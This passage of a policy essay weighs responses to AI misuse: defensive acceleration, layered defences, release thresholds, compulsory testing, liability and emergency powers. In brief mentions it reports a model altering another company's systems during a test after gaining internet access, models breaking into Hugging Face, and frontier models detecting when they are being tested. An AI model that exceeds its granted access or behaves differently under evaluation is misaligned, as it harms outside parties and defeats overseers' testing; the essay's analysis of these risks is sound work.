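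Somebody also has to notice the problem and choose among the responses. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. For phishing, a bank might notice that fraudulent emails had become more convincing, test whether training or a stricter login prevents more break-ins, adopt the better one and keep counting break-ins. They warn that the third step can stall because people don't know about the risk, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Software security has stalled at this step, since by November 2026 maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

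The companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road deaths as an encouraging precedent. They began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, helped by seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But by then cars had been killing large numbers of people for decades, so the precedent doesn't suggest that society will adapt quickly.

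### Is resilience too slow?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of the strategy d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters and secure software, and preferring those that give no extra power to a central authority. He cares about both because, where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control, a concern close to the worry about crackdowns.

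Vitalik Buterin accepts the criticism he found most compelling, that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before the defences, and proposes two stopgaps. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. New industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would authorise all of the chips or none. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He admits that both stopgaps have holes, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

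Buterin designed the pause for runaway superintelligence, and it would do less against misuse. It would delay stronger models, but anyone who already owned eight ordinary chips could keep running the published ones. It would also cut off defenders who rent computing power to find flaws or design vaccines.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answer the charge differently, by denying that restriction is faster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that governments urgently need resilience either way, because restrictions provide only months of delay. They note that defenders adapted to earlier flaw-finding tools without a ban, but concede that such transitions are painful, as in the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also concede that resilience depends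 on ordinary laws, budgets and cooperation between agencies, which the American government manages badly. If it doesn't improve, they expect it will be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that there is time for ordinary policymaking. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn any estimate of AI's limits. The record of 2026 gives this objection some force. Closed models went from first completing one of AISI's simulated attacks to breaking into its hardest network in about seven months. The American policy on DNA screening missed its deadline by more than twice as long. But licences and bans have to pass through the same slow institutions, so the pace of AI is only a weak reason to prefer restriction. It is a reason to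 start on defences before the danger is certain.

Two other critics doubt that defences can be sufficient or that people will build them in time. Buterin later wrote that defence should "armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves". In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees where such protection is feasible, but replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day. In the same discussion, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before that problem appeared. He is questioning whether people will bother to prepare, and the unreplenished mask stockpiles and the default passwords at water plants suggest that they often don't.

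Some people in the industry treat the time pressure as a reason to move faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the need for defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Smarter models could write more of the repairs, but organisations such as hospitals would still have to install them, so faster training would leave much of the present delay in place.

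### How much does another layer help?

If four independent layers of defence each stop 70% of attempts, about 0.8% of attempts get through all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or 8 out of 1,000. Now suppose that a common cause defeats all four layers in a tenth of attempts, and that the layers work as before in the rest. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed because of the common cause, and about 7 of the other 900 still get through. The total is about 107, or nearly 11%.

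| Defences | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers, each stopping 70% | 0.8% |
| Four layers with the common weakness | 10.7% |
| Those four, each improved to stop 90% outside the common cause | 10.0% |
| Those four at 70%, plus a fifth that shares the weakness | 10.2% |
| Those four at 70%, plus a fifth that does not share it | 3.2% |

Once layers share a weakness, improving them barely helps, while adding an ordinary layer of a different kind cuts successful attempts by more than two-thirds. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the shared weakness, because each would appear to stop 63% of attempts, only a little worse than 70%.

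In practice, many layers of defence fail together. Somebody who runs an open model privately escapes the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed model, and can fine-tune the open model to remove its refusals. Defenders' own software may also share a weakness. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many applications, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. Two companies might buy security products from different suppliers that rely on the same model to spot intruders, and an attacker could practise against a copy at home.

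In biology, DNA suppliers that check orders against the same list will miss the same new design. Tests and vaccines both require somebody to identify the pathogen first, and masks, tests and vaccines all require the public to cooperate. Buterin suggests that compulsory distancing and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic caused a backlash that may last for decades, which could make masks, tests and vaccines less effective in the next pandemic. Air filters work even if nobody has identified the pathogen or persuaded the public to cooperate, so they complement a vaccine programme better than a second vaccine would. But governments pay for air filters and most of the other defences, so a single budget cut can hit them all.

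### Setting a release against what a society can absorb

If defences reduce the harm a model can do, the decision to publish the model should depend partly on how good those defences are. Tse and colleagues apply this principle in the framework they published in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.ai. They assess the danger of a release from the settings in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, and what it could do after a well-resourced attacker had modified it. They then compare that danger with societal resilience, which includes DNA screening, cybersecurity and public education. A release crosses their threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable in two years if the defences improve.

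The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full if the risk stays acceptable even if other people remove its safeguards. It should release a yellow model in stages or limit access to approved users, and it should suspend the release of a red one. Z.ai gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company cited the model's potential for misuse and let vetted security partners test it first, then widened access through its service, and published the weights last.

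The framework has no formula for weighing danger against resilience and relies on "holistic judgment" instead. A developer that wants to release its model will usually make that judgment. It is also unclear whose resilience counts, because published weights reach every country on the same day. Misuse that Singapore could withstand might overwhelm a country with no DNA screening and few hospital beds. For a contagious disease, the least prepared country should probably set the standard, since an outbreak there can spread to everyone else. Because small increases in risk add up over successive releases, Tse and colleagues want developers to review their thresholds periodically.

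### Compulsory testing

An outside tester would reduce the conflict of interest. Three American proposals made by December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any such model's release. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI, which such rules would bind, also wants compulsory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing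 role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes similar plans from the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The government's existing voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that this makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from the same scrutiny.

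Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so opponents reply that testing them is pointless. This is a good objection to testing the model only as its developer supplies it, but a tester can instead measure the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers of open and closed models would both have to submit to testing, but the tests would differ, and an open model would have to show a wider margin of safety.

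Regulators should base the strictest duties on a model's measured abilities and use computing power only as a rough guide to which models need a closer look. This system would still miss models from developers outside the regulator's reach and dangers that no test covers. Tse and colleagues also note that frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. MacCarthy would make testing a condition of access to the American market for foreign models. That would give their developers a reason to comply, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights abroad.

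Even if a power to block models is effective, a government could use it against a developer it dislikes. The letter that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how quickly one official can use such a power. An American court would probably require a licensing system to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review, and these safeguards would make such abuse harder.

### Release in stages

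Developers have options between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed permanently. For models above a safety threshold that have clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues recommend allowing downloads only by researchers with verified credentials. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use the model without obtaining its weights.

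Giving the weights only to approved users is much less secure than keeping them on the developer's machines, because a single user can leak them. A rival may also release a comparable model openly without waiting. Özcan and colleagues describe how in 2025 Anthropic treated its closed Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in biology, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general tests. They concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

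Delaying a model's release is most useful when defenders have a list of things to finish before the delay ends. A developer could give software companies early access to a model that is good at hacking, and publish the weights once the companies had fixed the flaws it found in the most widely used programs. The developer would also need to set a final date, or one slow company could hold up the release indefinitely.

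The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A predictable schedule would help defenders plan, but the evaluators would have to be free to delay a release. The antitrust protection would also have to exclude agreements to set prices or divide up customers.

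### Liability for developers and hosts

Liability gives companies a reason to exceed the minimum standard that testing sets. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Suing the attacker won't compensate victims if the attacker is a terrorist who can't pay for the damage from a pandemic, or a foreign intelligence service that won't come to court.

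Buterin would still hold users liable first, because they choose what to do with a model, and then add the companies that serve and develop models, because they have money. He suggests that developers who keep more control over their models should have greater obligations, including using some of that control for the public's benefit. For a dangerous model, this would encourage the wrong decision, since a company could reduce its obligations by publishing the weights. Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway, but the best open ones are now only months behind. A court could instead judge an open developer by what it did before release, including whether it tested a fine-tuned version and acted on the result.

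It would be sensible to make hosting companies liable if they keep offering a model after a regulator has warned them that the model failed its test. But cautious companies might remove harmless models after any complaint, and companies in some countries would ignore the rule.

Buterin also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would push them to secure it. Under that rule, a poor hospital could face lawsuits on top of the damage from the attack. The law could spare owners who had taken basic precautions, such as two-factor login and tested backups.

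Liability deters least where the damage would be greatest, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The United States addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. A fund like this for AI could compensate victims even when nobody could prove which model the attacker had used.

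### Incident reports and contacts with China

Regulators need to know what attackers are doing before they can adjust these rules. The developer of a closed model can report the misuse it sees, but reports about an open model have to come from hosting companies, cloud companies and victims. As a partial substitute, Tse and colleagues suggest studying how people misuse a comparable closed model and assuming that private users of the open one try similar things.

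Liability can discourage reporting, because victims of an AI incident may fear that a report would help somebody sue them. To encourage reporting in aviation, the US regulator generally waives penalties for pilots' unintentional violations if they promptly report them to a confidential system run by NASA. A law on AI incidents could similarly keep the report itself out of court, while leaving anyone harmed free to prove their case with other evidence.

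Some incidents will involve a model from another country, most likely China. MacCarthy wrote in August that the United States and China were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. He wants the talks to stay narrow and technical, like the two countries' existing police cooperation against child abuse networks and online scam centres. The scientific groundwork is further along. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, Bengio and colleagues describe managing the misuse of open models as a shared international interest. They also made societal resilience a research area in its own right, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was insufficient.

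Under a modest but useful agreement, each government could warn the other when its testers found that a model gave novices serious help with a pandemic pathogen, and both would then withhold the weights of models with that ability. Disputes over chips could end the agreement at any time, and each side might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to slow a competitor. Joint tests would reduce that suspicion, but they would require each government to share some of its most sensitive knowledge.

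### Who pays, and who can't?

Companies will pay for defences that protect their own profits, but many defences mainly benefit other people, so governments have to fund those. In *Securing the Interface*, Moulange criticises supporters of defensive acceleration for repeating slogans without specifying what a government should do. A budget would be a good start, and governments should set one before an attack, because funding approved in a panic tends to be cut once the panic passes.

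Governments also have to decide which projects to fund. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, which directs public money towards projects with many small donors. He concedes that it can become a popularity contest and miss obscure software that much other software depends on. In his newer scheme, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extrapolate from those answers, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines each project's share of the money. This could suit neglected open-source software, but it would add little to the purchase of respirators, where a government already knows what it needs.

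Finance ministries may respond better to appeals to self-interest than to warnings. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that limits the damage from AI could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because it would keep more of the gains. AI companies could share the cost of the defences through a levy, as American vaccine makers do by paying a tax of 75 cents a dose into a fund for people injured by vaccines. Governments could collect the levy from companies that serve open or closed models, but not from people who run models privately.

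Many countries can't afford these defences. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing the world for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year, of which about $10 billion would have to be new international money. The Pandemic Fund, set up to help fill that gap, gave $338 million to 37 countries in its first round of grants. Rich countries benefit directly from paying more, because an outbreak detected early in a poorer country may never reach them.

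They have less self-interest in helping with cybersecurity, and help often comes late. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals crippled several ministries with ransomware. The following year, the United States promised it $25 million for cyber defence. Software suppliers could help such countries at little cost by making products secure by default and sending out free fixes. A ministry that has not been invited to an early-access programme can also use an open model to check its own systems.

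### Emergency powers written in advance

If an attack succeeds anyway, frightened legislators will want to act within days. Soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order works on a model that a company serves, but open-weight models can't have a kill switch and are exempt from a proposal to require one, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*. A law written in response to one incident may therefore do little about the next if it involves an open-weight model.

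Lawmakers who take more time can write a narrower law. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the version Congress eventually passed covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against an open model would burden many innocent users, so it should at least respond to demonstrated harm and follow normal lawmaking. A legislature can arrange that by agreeing on the powers before a crisis.

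Such a law could let the government order hosting sites and cloud companies to suspend one named model. An independent technical body would first have to find that the model had given an attacker substantial help that other tools would not have provided. The law would give no power to search personal devices or to suspend open models in general. A court would hear any challenge within days, and the order would lapse after a month unless the legislature renewed it. Even this narrow power could tempt a government to declare emergencies too readily, so the finding should come from people the government can't dismiss.

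Expiry dates have a poor record on their own. Britain passed a "temporary" law against terrorism eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. France ended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of 2015 after six extensions, but by then it had moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

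Expiry dates have sometimes worked. Canada's anti-terrorism law of 2001 gave the police powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning for five years, and Parliament let both lapse in 2007, though it restored them in 2013. An expiry date also helped to end the bulk collection of American telephone records in 2015, because it forced Congress to vote. By then, an independent oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and a federal appeal court had ruled it unlawful.

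These well-known cases are not a systematic count, but they suggest that a deadline is more effective when independent investigators and judges have examined the power first. It also matters who can renew the power. Bruce Ackerman, who feared a cycle of attacks and repressive laws, proposed that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority in the legislature, rising in steps to 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule that requires 60% for every extension after the first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, the South African government relied for two years on a disaster law that let a minister renew the restrictions month by month. An emergency law for AI models would need to close off such alternatives, including the export controls that the US government used in June. Before the first vote on renewal, the independent body should also report whether suspending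 the model has hindered any attackers.
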